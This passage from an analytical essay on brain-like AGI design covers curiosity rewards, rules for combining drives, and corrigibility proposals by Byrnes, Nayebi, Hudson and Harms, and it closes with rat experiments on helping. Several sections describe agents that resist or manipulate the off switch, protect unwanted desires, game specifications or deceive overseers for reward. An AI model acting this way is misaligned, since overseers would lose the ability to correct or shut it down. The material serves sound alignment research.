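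The same signal can also serve as a warning. When a language model writes several answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score, the winner may be a strange answer that the scorer overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes answers for RND-style novelty and finds that this can reduce such specification gaming. The result is worrying for an AGI whose alignment drive relies on learned detectors of people's feelings, because those detectors would be least reliable in unfamiliar situations and a curiosity drive would keep leading the agent into such situations.

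### Fading curiosity out

Byrnes thinks that designers will need a curiosity drive early in training but can probably switch it off later. In his example, an AGI that already knows a lot about the world is trying to invent a better solar cell. It will look for new information and surprises because it has learned that doing so helps with inventions, so it no longer needs a reward for curiosity. An agent starting from scratch hasn't learned this yet, so it needs the innate drive.

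Some curiosity rewards would fade without anyone switching them off. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends separating the uncertainty that experience can reduce from pure chance, and letting the reward fall to zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed schedule for phasing out a curiosity reward, random network distillation (RND), in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where players need a long series of correct moves to score at all. They lowered the reward's weight steadily until it reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the weight neared zero and never recovered.

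This shows that switching curiosity off too early is harmful, and Byrnes gives no test for when an agent is ready to do without it. It doesn't refute him, because these agents were nothing like an AGI that could work out for itself why exploring is useful.

The drive may also have effects that last after it fades. In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes warns that a reward added only to make an agent capable still feeds into the value function, and that the resulting desires are hard to predict. The agent might come to love inventing ever harder mathematics problems and use up all the resources it can reach on them. Once the reward stopped, the learning rule would tend to weaken this desire. But an agent that understood its own motivation might act to protect the desire, much as people who plan to work put their phone across the room so they won't be tempted to stop.

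Even if the innate curiosity drive fades completely, the agent can still be curious as a means to its other goals. If it wants a better solar cell badly enough, it still has a reason to finish an experiment after its supervisor tells it to stop. But the strength of its curiosity now depends on the goals that the knowledge serves, so an agent that mainly wanted to help people would be curious about how to help them.

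### Making the curiosity reward cancel out

Designers can also keep a reward for exploring but make it sum to zero. Forbes and colleagues describe two robots that illustrate why this helps. One was rewarded for touching a football, so it stood next to the ball and vibrated. The other was rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal, so it rode in small circles, collecting the reward on each approach with no penalty for moving away.

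In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to charge for moving away. Designers give each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might express how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives an extra reward, where γ is the discount factor:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted extras are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^N Φ(s_N) − γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1))]

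Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the path goes on forever and the potentials stay within limits, γ^N shrinks the first term to zero. If the task ends, designers can set the final potential to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on where the agent started. Every policy (a rule for choosing actions) therefore gains or loses the same amount from a given start, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

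Suppose the source of endless novelty in the earlier example is a noisy TV with a potential of 10, and everywhere else has a potential of 0. The agent earns 0.99 × 10 − 0 = 9.9 by walking up to the TV. It then loses 0.1 on each step it watches (0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1), which adds up to a discounted loss of 9.9 if it watches forever. If it leaves on the next step instead, it loses 10, which is also 9.9 after discounting. The visit nets zero either way, so the agent takes the task reward of 5. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) suggests treating curiosity like this, with prediction error as the potential. The agent would then gain reward when it turned to the TV and lose reward when it looked away.

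Most curiosity rewards don't fit the 1999 theorem, because they depend on the agent's whole history and not just on its current state. Forbes and colleagues extended it in 2024. In the simplest version of their method, the agent receives its curiosity reward until the last step of an episode, when the algorithm subtracts the total, scaled up to offset discounting. A more general version can subtract each reward after a fixed delay. They prove that neither version changes which policies are best, as long as the reward doesn't depend on what the agent does later. Empowerment usually does, so the proof doesn't cover it. In two small test worlds, the methods kept agents from settling on a bad policy and sometimes sped up learning.

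Methods that give a curiosity reward and later take it back failed in Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes can be very long. With a discount factor of 0.99, taking back a reward of 1 after 1,000 steps requires a penalty of 1/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 23,000. When Forbes and colleagues tried the end-of-episode version there in 2025, the penalty became enormous and the agent never scored. Shorter delays worked better but still did worse than plain RND.

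Their replacement, called ADOPS, keeps separate estimates of how much task reward and how much curiosity reward each action will bring. It adjusts the curiosity reward only when that reward would make a worse action look better or one of the best actions look worse. A version that phased in the correction during training outperformed plain RND over 20 runs of each (p = 0.038). ADOPS also works without episodes. That would matter for a brain-like AGI, which Byrnes expects to learn in one extremely long episode, with no final step at which to offset the curiosity reward.

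In some tasks, a curiosity reward needs no correction. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) considers a task in which an agent reproduces a dictated sequence. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, a curiosity reward of any weight leaves the best policies unchanged, because getting more of the sequence right never lowers the total curiosity reward.

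All these proofs apply only to the best possible policies, so an agent that is still learning, or that never finds the best policy, can still get distracted. The proofs also take the rest of the reward function as given. If a drive to make money outweighs the alignment drive, or if the agent can earn the alignment signal by deceiving people, shaping the curiosity reward leaves that fault in place.

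### Tuning the weight automatically

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, let curiosity influence the agent only as much as it helps with the task. Their algorithm, EIPO, trains two policies together, one on the task reward alone and one on the mixture

(1 + α) r_task + r_curiosity

The mixed policy is supposed to earn as much task reward as the other policy. The algorithm raises α when the mixed policy falls behind and lowers it when the mixed policy is ahead, and lowering α gives curiosity more weight. Dividing the mixture by 1 + α shows that this is the same as adjusting β = 1/(1 + α) throughout training.

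The first test of EIPO used a small world with a reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where dots appeared in new places each time. Agents with a fixed curiosity weight were distracted by the dots and did worse than agents with no curiosity. Under EIPO, α fell for about the first 500,000 steps while the agent explored, and rose after it found the reward.

The main test covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs of each method per game. Chen and colleagues estimated how likely one method was to outscore another. RND with a fixed weight had a 49% chance of beating an agent with no curiosity, so on average it made no difference. EIPO had a 65% chance of beating the agent with no curiosity and a 59% chance of beating one whose curiosity faded on a fixed schedule. In a handful of games, it also outperformed fixed weights tuned separately for each game. In most games, α rose over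 time, as Byrnes's argument would suggest. But in Carnival α fell late in training and the score jumped, so a schedule that only reduces curiosity would have been wrong for that game.

With a different curiosity reward, the gains were less consistent. On the hard games where curiosity helps most, EIPO's average score was higher than RND's, but the uncertainty was too large for the difference to mean much.

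EIPO also relies on having a task reward worth protecting. In Atari, that reward is the score. In an AGI, r_task would include several drives, and the algorithm would protect their total, even if the agent traded some concern for people for more success at its job. Designers could try to protect only the alignment drive, but they would then need to train a second policy on that drive for comparison. Without curiosity, that policy might be too incompetent to be a useful comparison.

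### Whether concern for others must be added separately

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, gives these drives a much larger role. In an online exchange with Byrnes, Cannell argued that curiosity and empowerment are the primary human drives and are nearly unavoidable in an AGI. Unlike an Atari game, the real world has no score, and almost any long-term goal first requires knowledge and influence. An agent that seeks both for their own sake will therefore learn what it needs for its later goals. Cannell also thinks that hunger and pain saturate too quickly to train a whole brain, and that the wish for status is mostly a wish for influence over people.

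Cannell considers drives such as curiosity and empowerment completely unsafe on their own. Altruism would need a separate mechanism to mix other people's goals, as the agent understands them, into the agent's own. Cannell expects this mechanism to be more fragile than curiosity or empowerment, and says the hard part is keeping altruism in balance with these drives as the agent becomes more capable. Most attempts to give an AGI a particular goal would either fail to make it powerful or produce an agent that mainly seeks power.

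Byrnes agreed that an AGI needs this kind of drive early in training and could be competent without any circuitry for altruism. But he saw no need for a separate empowerment drive, because a curious agent would work out that influence helps it learn. He also traced the wish for status at least partly to social drives.

They also disagreed about Rule 110. Cannell thought empowerment avoids the problem, since patterns in one's head give no control over the world. Cannell also doubted that a drive to attend to speech is necessary, because infants hear so much speech that any competent learner would model it. Language models support this to some extent, as they learned language without an innate interest in voices. But developers chose their training data, whereas an agent that chooses its own experiences could still ignore people.

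They also differed on what developers will do. Cannell thought giving an AGI curiosity and a reward for raising a bank balance would obviously be disastrous. Byrnes agreed, but thought there was a good chance somebody would try it anyway.

So on either view, concern for people has to come from something designers add on purpose. Cannell's argument also implies a limit to what fading can achieve, because an agent with almost any long-term goal has reasons to seek influence, whether or not the reward function rewards it.

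### How a dislike of confusion could support honesty

A competence drive can also help an alignment drive. Byrnes's "desire-first" route to honesty starts from a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, both closely related to curiosity. These feelings wouldn't make an agent honest by themselves. Any agent with goals will learn to avoid confusion, because confusion makes those goals harder to reach, and understanding is useful to a skilled liar too. The agent would become honest only if social drives turned these feelings into pride in being truthful.

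*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests two ways this might happen. One is through admiration. Bob already loves wine, so some of that good feeling attaches to anyone he hears talking eagerly about it.

The other possibility is that thoughts about one's own pleasure in something spill over into thoughts about sharing it. Byrnes once attributed this to a mistaken belief that other people have the same tastes. If that were the cause, a smart AGI would soon correct the mistake and lose the motive. He now leans towards explaining it as a kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which doesn't depend on a false belief and so could persist in a very intelligent agent. He is still quite uncertain about this but considers the question important to settle.

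He thinks compassion may develop in a similar way. People learn that it is good to have compassionate friends, and many come to take pride in being compassionate themselves.

If honesty grew from an innate delight in understanding, fading out curiosity would be riskier. An agent that valued understanding only as a means might have no reason to admire people who explain things well, so designers might have to keep part of the drive or wait until the pride was firmly established. Byrnes also worries that such a roundabout motive might not survive new technologies, extreme power or the agent's ability to modify itself. He would like researchers to develop a general way of describing innate drives that would show why this plan works, if it does, and might lead to a better one.

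## Rules for combining drives

An agent with both an alignment drive and a curiosity drive needs a rule for turning their scores into a choice. The reward formula used so far is a weighted sum, the simplest way to turn several scores into one number (scalarization). Other rules can produce very different behaviour from the same weights.

Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between helping people (h) and exploring (e). Each hour of helping produces one unit of help, and each hour of exploring produces k units of discovery, where k starts at 1. The designers care slightly more about helping, so they weight it 0.51 and exploring 0.49.

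### Weighted sums

With a weighted sum, the agent maximizes

0.51h + 0.49ke

Ten hours of helping score 5.1, ten hours of exploring score 4.9, and any mixture falls in between, so the agent helps for all 10 hours. The weights only set what an hour of each activity is worth, so nearly equal weights don't produce the nearly even split that designers might have expected. If exploring becomes 5% more productive, an hour of it is worth 0.49 × 1.05 = 0.5145, and the agent stops helping altogether. The switch comes when k, the multiplier on exploring's productivity, passes 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04.

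The change is this abrupt because the tenth hour counts as much as the first. If the novelty wore off during the day, the agent would eventually go back to helping. A weighted sum responds to what an hour achieves, which is often what designers want. But it doesn't guarantee any help, because a large enough gain in discovery makes up for any loss of help.

Adjusting the weights can't always produce a compromise. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours certain trade-offs, even good ones. For example, suppose that spending the whole day on one activity yields 10 units of one reward and none of the other, while splitting the day yields only 4 units of each because switching wastes time. If the weights add up to 1, the mixed day always scores 4 and the better of the two unmixed days scores at least 5, so no choice of weights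 will make the agent pick the mixed day.

### Logarithms and other concave rules

A concave rule makes each extra unit count for less than the one before. With logarithms, the agent maximizes

0.51 ln h + 0.49 ln(ke)

Another hour of helping now adds about 0.51/h, and another hour of exploring adds about 0.49/e. The best split makes these equal, which gives 5.1 hours of helping and 4.9 of exploring. Since ln(ke) = ln k + ln e, changing k, the productivity of exploring, adds the same constant to the score of every split, so it doesn't change which split is best.

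This rule keeps the agent from abandoning either activity, because the score falls without limit as h or e approaches zero. But the split stays fixed even when it should change. In an emergency, an hour of helping might save ten times as many people as usual, and the agent would still explore for 4.9 hours. New drives also take time from old ones. A third activity with a weight of 0.5 would cut helping to 10 × 0.51/1.5 = 3.4 hours. Logarithms also need positive numbers, so designers would have to decide how to score pain or harm.

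Square roots are a milder choice. They give 5.2 hours of helping when k is 1, 3.5 when k is 2 and 1.0 when k is 10. The agent moves gradually towards the more productive activity, but it can still end up helping very little.

### Maximin and its softer versions

Another approach is to prioritize the least satisfied drive. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a maximin rule that ranks policies by their lowest score on any objective. In the example, the agent maximizes the smaller of h and ke, so it spends 5 hours on each.

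Maximin keeps the agent from neglecting any drive, but a drive that scores poorly can take up most of its time. If exploring yields only 0.1 units an hour, the agent explores for 9.1 hours and helps for 0.9 to equalize the two scores.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, soften the rule. They start from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and put each score through a curve that is gentle for gains and steep for losses. A simple example is ln(1 + x) for positive x and 1 − e^(−x) for negative x. With equal weights, a gain of 0.11 in discovery offsets a loss of 0.1 in help, so the agent trades small amounts almost one for one. A loss of 3 in help would take a gain of about 190 million in discovery to offset.

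Smith and colleagues tested a function of this kind, called SFELLA, against an older method called MORE in a simulated foraging task. When they added a new resource that didn't run out as the agent worked, the SFELLA agent collected more of it and gave up very little of the old resource. How a rule like this behaves depends heavily on where designers set zero. If they set it too high, the agent counts an ordinary day as a loss of help and neglects everything else to avoid it. If they set it too low, the agent counts serious neglect as only a smaller gain.

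### Thresholds and lexicographic ordering

Designers can also add a minimum to the weighted sum. The agent maximizes

0.51h + 0.49ke, subject to h ≥ 4

The agent still helps for all 10 hours when k is 1. When exploring becomes 5% more productive, it cuts helping to 4 hours instead of zero.

Requiring at least 4 hours of help a day protects that amount, but gives the agent no reason to do more. Designers also have to specify what the agent does when it can't reach the minimum. In Skalse and Abate's version of the rule, it then gets as close as possible and ignores exploring entirely. Their minimum applies to the expected total, so an agent that helps for 8 hours on half of all days and not at all on the others would satisfy it.

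Lexicographic ordering is stricter. The agent ranks options by how much they help and considers exploring only to break ties. It helps for all 10 hours because no amount of discovery can outweigh the alignment drive. But exact ties are rare when time is continuous, so curiosity would have almost no influence. An agent that started from scratch under this rule might never become competent enough to help anyone. Designers could treat all amounts of helping of 4 hours or more as tied, and the agent would then help for 4 hours and explore for 6.

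The table shows how many hours the agent spends helping under each rule.

| Rule | What the agent maximizes | k = 1 | k = 1.05 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.51h + 0.49ke | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Square roots | 0.51√h + 0.49√(ke) | 5.2 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Logarithms | 0.51 ln h + 0.49 ln(ke) | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Maximin | the smaller of h and ke | 5.0 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Sum with a minimum | 0.51h + 0.49ke, with h ≥ 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
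| Lexicographic | h, then ke to break ties | 10 | 10 | 10 |

As Vamplew and colleagues note, a single number cannot represent every lexicographic ordering. Each level of helping would need its own stretch of the number line, wide enough to fit every level of exploring, and there are too many levels between 0 and 10 hours for that. A single number does work if help comes in whole hours and discovery can never exceed 10 units. The agent can then maximize 11h + ke, because each hour of helping adds 11, which is more than all the available discovery. If discovery could rise by more than 11 units, the agent would give up an hour of helping for it.

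### What a single reward cannot express

Reinforcement learning usually uses a reward that is a single number and depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate prove that such a reward can express a rule for combining objectives only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, that excludes lexicographic ordering, maximin and thresholds.

Suppose an agent can choose at each step between one unit of help and one unit of discovery. Under maximin, it should choose whichever it has accumulated less of, but a reward that depends only on the present can't reflect those totals.

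Logarithms have a similar problem. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no reward's total equals the logarithm of another reward's total in every possible history. Taking the logarithm of each hour's reward doesn't help, because the tenth hour of helping has to count for less than the first.

The first proof requires the single reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. If designers care only about which policy is best, they can find a reward that makes any given fixed, deterministic policy the best one. Skalse and Abate use the stricter test because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy. That seems right for a brain-like AGI, since its behavior would always be less than optimal.

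Designers can get some of the benefit by giving the reward function a running total of the hours the agent has helped today. A context gate can then make the first 4 hours worth more than the rest, much as hunger makes the first bites of a meal worth more than the last.

Designers could also keep the signals separate, with a learned value estimate for each drive, and combine the estimates only when the agent chooses an action. In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximizing a single reward could produce general intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues replied in favour of separate signals, arguing that they let an agent keep learning about a drive that currently carries little weight, so it can adapt at once if priorities change. People can also see which trade-off led to a bad decision.

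Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose AI has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the AI keeps the two objectives separate, it can recognize that it doesn't know which trade-off people want, and ask someone or shut down safely. The researchers concede that a superintelligent system might still deceive its overseers.

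They also argue that brains work this way. Part of the prefrontal cortex seems to represent value in something like a common currency, but the exchange rate changes as an animal gets hungry or thirsty. That evidence also fits a weighted sum with context gates, so it doesn't settle which design brains use.

Some goals are hard to express even with separate signals, because they concern what could happen. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Designers can write an ordinary reward with the same effect for any one environment, but they must first work out which states allow a return. No ordinary reward works in every environment unless the instruction is trivial. "People should always be able to switch the agent off" has the same form. A reward for actual shutdowns would encourage the agent to get itself switched off, and a penalty for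 them would encourage it to resist.

### Why the written weights can mislead

A drive's influence on a decision depends on both its weight and how much its signal differs between the options the agent is considering. If help scores run from 0 to 1 and curiosity scores from 0 to 100, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 let helping contribute at most 0.51 and curiosity as much as 49. But a curiosity signal stuck at 100 would add 49 to every option and change no decisions.

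Designers who know the ranges can choose a weight to suit them. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes search agents that earn one score for the quality of their answer and another for finding useful material along the way. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the second has a weight of 0.25. A perfect answer therefore beats a worthless one, which can score at most 0.25. The bonus can still change the ranking when answers are closer in quality. An answer that scores 0.4 and earns the full bonus totals 0.65, which beats an answer that scores 0.5 and earns no bonus. Before training with the combined reward, the researchers applied several weights to 3,840 saved attempts to check how the rankings would change.

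A brain-like AGI would be harder to calibrate, because its signals would change size as it learned. Its curiosity signal might shrink, while its effects on people might grow as it became more powerful.

One option is to normalize each drive's signal. A method called PopArt tracks the average and spread of the totals an agent is learning to predict, and rescales them to a standard size. It also adjusts the last layer of the network so that existing predictions stay the same. If designers applied it to each drive separately, no drive would dominate just because its numbers were large.

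Normalization can also shrink the penalty for harming someone as the agent does it more often. Suppose designers divide each signal by its standard deviation, and harming someone scores −100 while every other step scores 0. If the agent does harm once in 10,000 steps, the standard deviation is about 1, and each harm still counts for about −100. If the agent does harm on half of all steps, the standard deviation is 50, and each harm counts for only −2.

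Multi-objective MPO is a training method that limits each objective's influence on the policy. For each objective, it works out a change to the policy that would improve that objective alone and caps the size of the change. It then trains one policy to match all the changed versions as well as it can. Designers set priorities through the caps, so multiplying a signal by 1,000 makes no difference. As with logarithms, this has a drawback, because if the stakes for people suddenly became 1,000 times higher across the board, the alignment drive would have no more influence on the policy than before.

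### Byrnes's plan with two scores

Designers face the same choices when they try to combine a task with corrigibility. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes sketches an AI that scores plans on both making paperclips and keeping humans in control, but he leaves open how to combine the two scores.

The rule for combining drives can change which plan wins. Suppose one plan scores 9 for paperclips and 1 for control, and another scores 5 for each. A simple average rates them equally. Multiplying the scores gives 9 and 25, so the second plan wins, and requiring a minimum of 4 for control rules out the first plan. If the paperclip score has no upper limit, an average also lets enough paperclips make up for any loss of control.

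Byrnes expects the agent to preserve its control score to some extent. It would reject a plan to remove the score, or to build a successor without it, because the plan would score badly on human control. He admits that this doesn't cover accidents, and that an agent that cared only about paperclips would make more of them than this one would. When a plan is so strange that the concept of control no longer clearly applies, he suggests that the agent could lower the plan's score or ask a person, but he considers this an unsolved problem.

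A commenter objected that the proposal was far too abstract and asked for a mathematical version in a toy environment. Without one, nobody can tell whether a control score strong enough to keep the agent safe would also make it useless. The commenter also worried that an agent might disempower people through many steps that each seemed only slightly unhelpful.

Byrnes replied that neither he nor anyone else can formalize how a mind matches plans to a fuzzy concept. People do this with ideas such as "going to the football game", so he thinks an AGI could too. He had meant only to rebut the claim that this line of research is doomed, and he said he had become somewhat more sceptical of the research since writing a later essay on the idea. His reply does rebut that claim, but it doesn't give designers anything to test.

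Another commenter identified a more specific problem. Suppose the agent prefers histories in which a person presses the off switch and the agent turns off to histories in which a person presses the switch and the agent stays on. The agent may then have a reason to influence whether anyone presses the switch. People want the agent to turn off *because* they pressed the switch, and to do so whenever they choose. That is a condition on what could happen, like the instruction about returning to the start.

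### Strict weight gaps

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, presented at a workshop in January 2026, supplies the kind of mathematics that the commenter asked for. It studies a game in which an assistant has an action in mind and has three options. The assistant can disable the off switch and act, shut itself down, or wait for a person to either approve the action or shut the assistant off.

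The assistant adds up five scores:

- Deference is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down.
- Switch access carries a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
- Truthfulness is +1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise.
- Caution carries a penalty of up to 1 for changing a range of side measures, compared with doing nothing.
- Task usefulness lies between −B and B.

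Their weights, α₁ to α₅, must decrease in that order and leave these gaps:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅

Here |c| is the smallest caution penalty that an irreversible step can bring. If B is 1 and |c| is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 are enough. With these weights, an assistant that acts without approval instead of waiting loses 2 × 10 = 20 from deference and gains at most 12 from truthfulness, 5 from caution and 2 from the task, or 19 in total. It gains nothing from switch access, because acting disables the switch. The assistant therefore waits, however useful the task is.

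This weighted sum behaves like a lexicographic ordering because the lower-priority scores are bounded and the higher-priority ones change in large enough steps. The sum 11h + ke works for the same reason. An unbounded curiosity reward would break the ordering.

For a single round, Nayebi proves that every best policy waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible side effects. The proof tolerates small errors in the scores and in planning. If ε measures those errors, the chance of a violation is at most

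ε(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

The Δs are the margins by which waiting, honesty and caution win. In the example they are 1, 5 and 0.5, so an ε of 0.01 allows at most a 3.2% chance of a violation.

The result for many rounds needs a much stronger assumption. Each margin must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and S is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for caution is always less than α₄, while S is more than four times α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. With the example weights, γ must be below 0.009. Skalse and Abate give 0.9 or more as typical for γ. The theorem therefore covers only agents that care very little about the next step, which excludes any AGI that could run a company for years.

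The proofs also assume that designers can score truthfulness against the real state of the world and that any copies the assistant makes inherit its values. In a brain-like AGI, the five scores would be terms in the reward function, and the gaps between their weights would have to persist through the learning that turns reward into desires. The assistant also needs approval for every action, so it can work only as fast as people can check its proposals.

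Nayebi also proves that no single reward can make an agent meet all the usual criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. The criteria are that the agent shuts down when asked, neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown, builds only corrigible successors and otherwise pursues its goal. In these environments, shutdown brings zero reward forever, some catastrophes earn positive reward, and the agent can rewire its reward to more than twice the normal maximum. The five-score agent also maximizes a single sum, so its protection comes from scoring deference directly and giving it enough weight.

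### Removing the reason to resist

Giving deference much more weight than the task makes it strong enough to override the task when the two conflict. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) instead tries to remove the conflict, so that even a tiny reward for accepting correction is enough.

The method first gives the agent a free way to reject updates, including shutdown. With each action *a*, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject any update that people send. Let Q(s, a, reject) be the total reward that the original goal would bring if the agent took action *a* in state *s* and rejected updates. The new reward is

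R = Q(s, a, reject) + δ if the agent accepts updates

R = Q(s, a, reject) if it rejects them

The bonus δ can be any positive number. The new goal has a discount factor of 0, so the agent optimizes only for this immediate reward. The prediction Q still accounts for the future, which is how the agent can carry out long plans.

Suppose a task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch subtracts 1, and there is a 40% chance that people will want to stop the agent. Under the original goal, the agent expects 10 if it does the task and ignores requests to stop, 9 if it unplugs the switch, and 6 if it does the task but obeys them, so it ignores people. With the new reward and a δ of 0.1, it expects 10.1 if it does the task but obeys, 10 if it ignores people, and at most 9.1 if it unplugs the switch, so it obeys.

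This amounts to a lexicographic ordering with the task first and obedience second. Obedience can come second because the agent can take each action while either accepting or rejecting updates, and the task score is the same either way, so obedience only has to break ties.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that the agent performs as well as before until someone sends an update. The corrigibility proof assumes that the original goal places no value on blocking updates for its own sake, and that the agent loses nothing by rejecting them. The agent must lose something by blocking updates in any other way, or it will have no reason to avoid doing so. The performance proof also assumes that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal is, except on the chance that the goal changes. People might break that assumption by treating an agent differently once they knew it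 would accept correction, though Hudson expects this to help the agent.

Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent on its way to a goal could disable tiles that sent shutdown commands, some legitimate and some not. Agents with the transformed reward usually disabled only the illegitimate ones, while agents using the alternatives almost never behaved as intended. In the second, agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made them pick only ripe fruit. A large reward for being updated worked fairly well, but it also led agents to seek updates, often ignoring ripe fruit beside them.

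The ICML 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds a proof that these goals perform best among corrigible ones. It also reports corrigible behaviour in language models given the goal in their prompt. This is evidence that models can follow such a goal when prompted with it, but not that training would instil it.

The main difficulty would be getting a brain-like AGI to care about its score for the present action while being indifferent to everything that the score predicts. Byrnes expects an AGI to need desires about the future, and these would again give it a reason to resist updates. Even if the method worked, accepting an update wouldn't undo harm that the agent had already done, and people would still have to notice the problem and know what to change.

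### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would avoid the balancing problem by leaving out the other goals. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose AI models whose overriding objective is to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control them. Such a model would work on a cure for cancer only because those people asked it to.

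The argument for making corrigibility an agent's only goal is that almost any other goal gives it reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and protect itself from change. In Wiblin's interview, Harms says it is fragile to build an agent that wants both to cure cancer and to be corrigible, because the first desire constantly works against the second. Even good values could become distorted as an AI improved itself, and it might then fight to keep the distorted version. An agent that only wanted to be corrigible would have no such values to defend.

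This argument has no proof. Harms proposed a formal definition based on people's power to get what they want, but discarded it after finding that an agent maximizing it would have a reason to ruin the universe. In October 2025, Harms said almost nobody had tested the approach. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at the same institute, doubts that aiming for corrigibility alone would make an early superintelligence behave any better. The agent could also be misused, since it would have no morals of its own and would obey whoever controlled it. Harms calls the plan extremely dangerous and would rather see AI development slow down.

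A brain-like AGI could not start out this way, because it would need curiosity early in training. Even if designers later faded out the competence drives, the AGI could keep a learned love of inventing mathematics problems, which is the kind of competing goal Harms wants to exclude.

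## How animals and people trade concern for others against other motives

Researchers can estimate the strength of a social motive by making it conflict with another motive. They offer an animal or a person a reward that leaves another individual worse off, then vary the offer until the choice changes. The point where it changes shows how much reward it takes to outweigh concern for the other, such as one or two pellets of food for a shock to a neighbour. Most experiments don't find this point and show only which motive was stronger in one set-up.

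### Freeing a companion when there is chocolate

In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was trapped in a restrainer. The free rat had no training in opening the restrainer, but could release its cagemate by tipping the door over, which took some force. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door within minutes. Only 5 of 40 rats learned to open it in control set-ups, such as an empty restrainer or one that held a toy rat.

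Nine other rats then faced two restrainers, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. From the sixth day on, they opened both equally fast. A control group, whose first restrainer was empty, opened the chocolate one much sooner than the empty one. The paper concludes that freeing a companion is worth about as much to a rat as chocolate. The free rats also left some chocolate for their companions. They had previously eaten more than seven chips in one meal, but here they ate 3.5 on average, compared with 4.8 in the control group.

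This doesn't show how much food a rat would give up to help a cagemate, because the rats didn't have to choose. They could open both doors, so helping meant a short delay and fewer chips. Speed is also a loose measure of value, since an animal may hurry towards two things even if it wants one much more than the other. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, taught rats to open the door before the test and got a different ranking. The rats opened it more readily for a cagemate than for an empty restrainer, but less readily than for food.

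The rats that failed to help may have cared just as much as those that helped. All six females in the main experiment learned to open the door, while about a third of the males did not. The rats that learned had been quicker to approach the edge of an open cage in an earlier test of boldness. A timid rat might be just as upset by its companion's distress and still do nothing, so a failure to help could come from a weak social drive or from strong fear.

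It is also unclear what the helpers wanted. To test whether they wanted company, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues changed the exit to lead into a separate arena. Nine rats kept freeing their companions for weeks, though the researchers had first excluded three that weren't opening the door. The researchers acknowledge that the rats may have been ending their own distress, not their companion's. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* (2019) offers a simpler explanation for mice, that they are interested in the restraint tool. An agent that only wants to end its own discomfort can also stop paying attention, as Byrnes describes for sympathy.

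### The price of a shock in sugar pellets

A lever experiment comes closer to measuring how much reward a rat will give up to avoid harming another. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) let rats choose between two levers that delivered sugar pellets. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, the researchers wired that lever to shock a second rat in the next compartment.

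When both levers gave one pellet, 9 of 24 rats switched away from the shock lever by more than chance would explain, cutting their use of it by 25% to 80%. Without any shocks, only 1 of 14 rats switched. In another control group, the neighbours received the same number of shocks at times unrelated to the lever presses, and none of the 8 rats switched. Seeing a neighbour in distress therefore did not make the rats switch unless their own lever presses caused the shocks.

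The researchers then made the shock lever give more food than the other lever. When it gave two pellets and the other lever gave one, 3 of 7 rats switched, giving up one pellet to spare a neighbour a shock. When it gave three pellets, so that switching meant giving up two, none of 11 rats switched.

These groups are too small to locate the limit more precisely. The experiment also can't show whether the rats responded to the difference between the levers (one or two extra pellets) or to the ratio (double or triple). The distinction matters to anyone copying the rule, because a weighted sum responds to differences and a logarithm responds to ratios.

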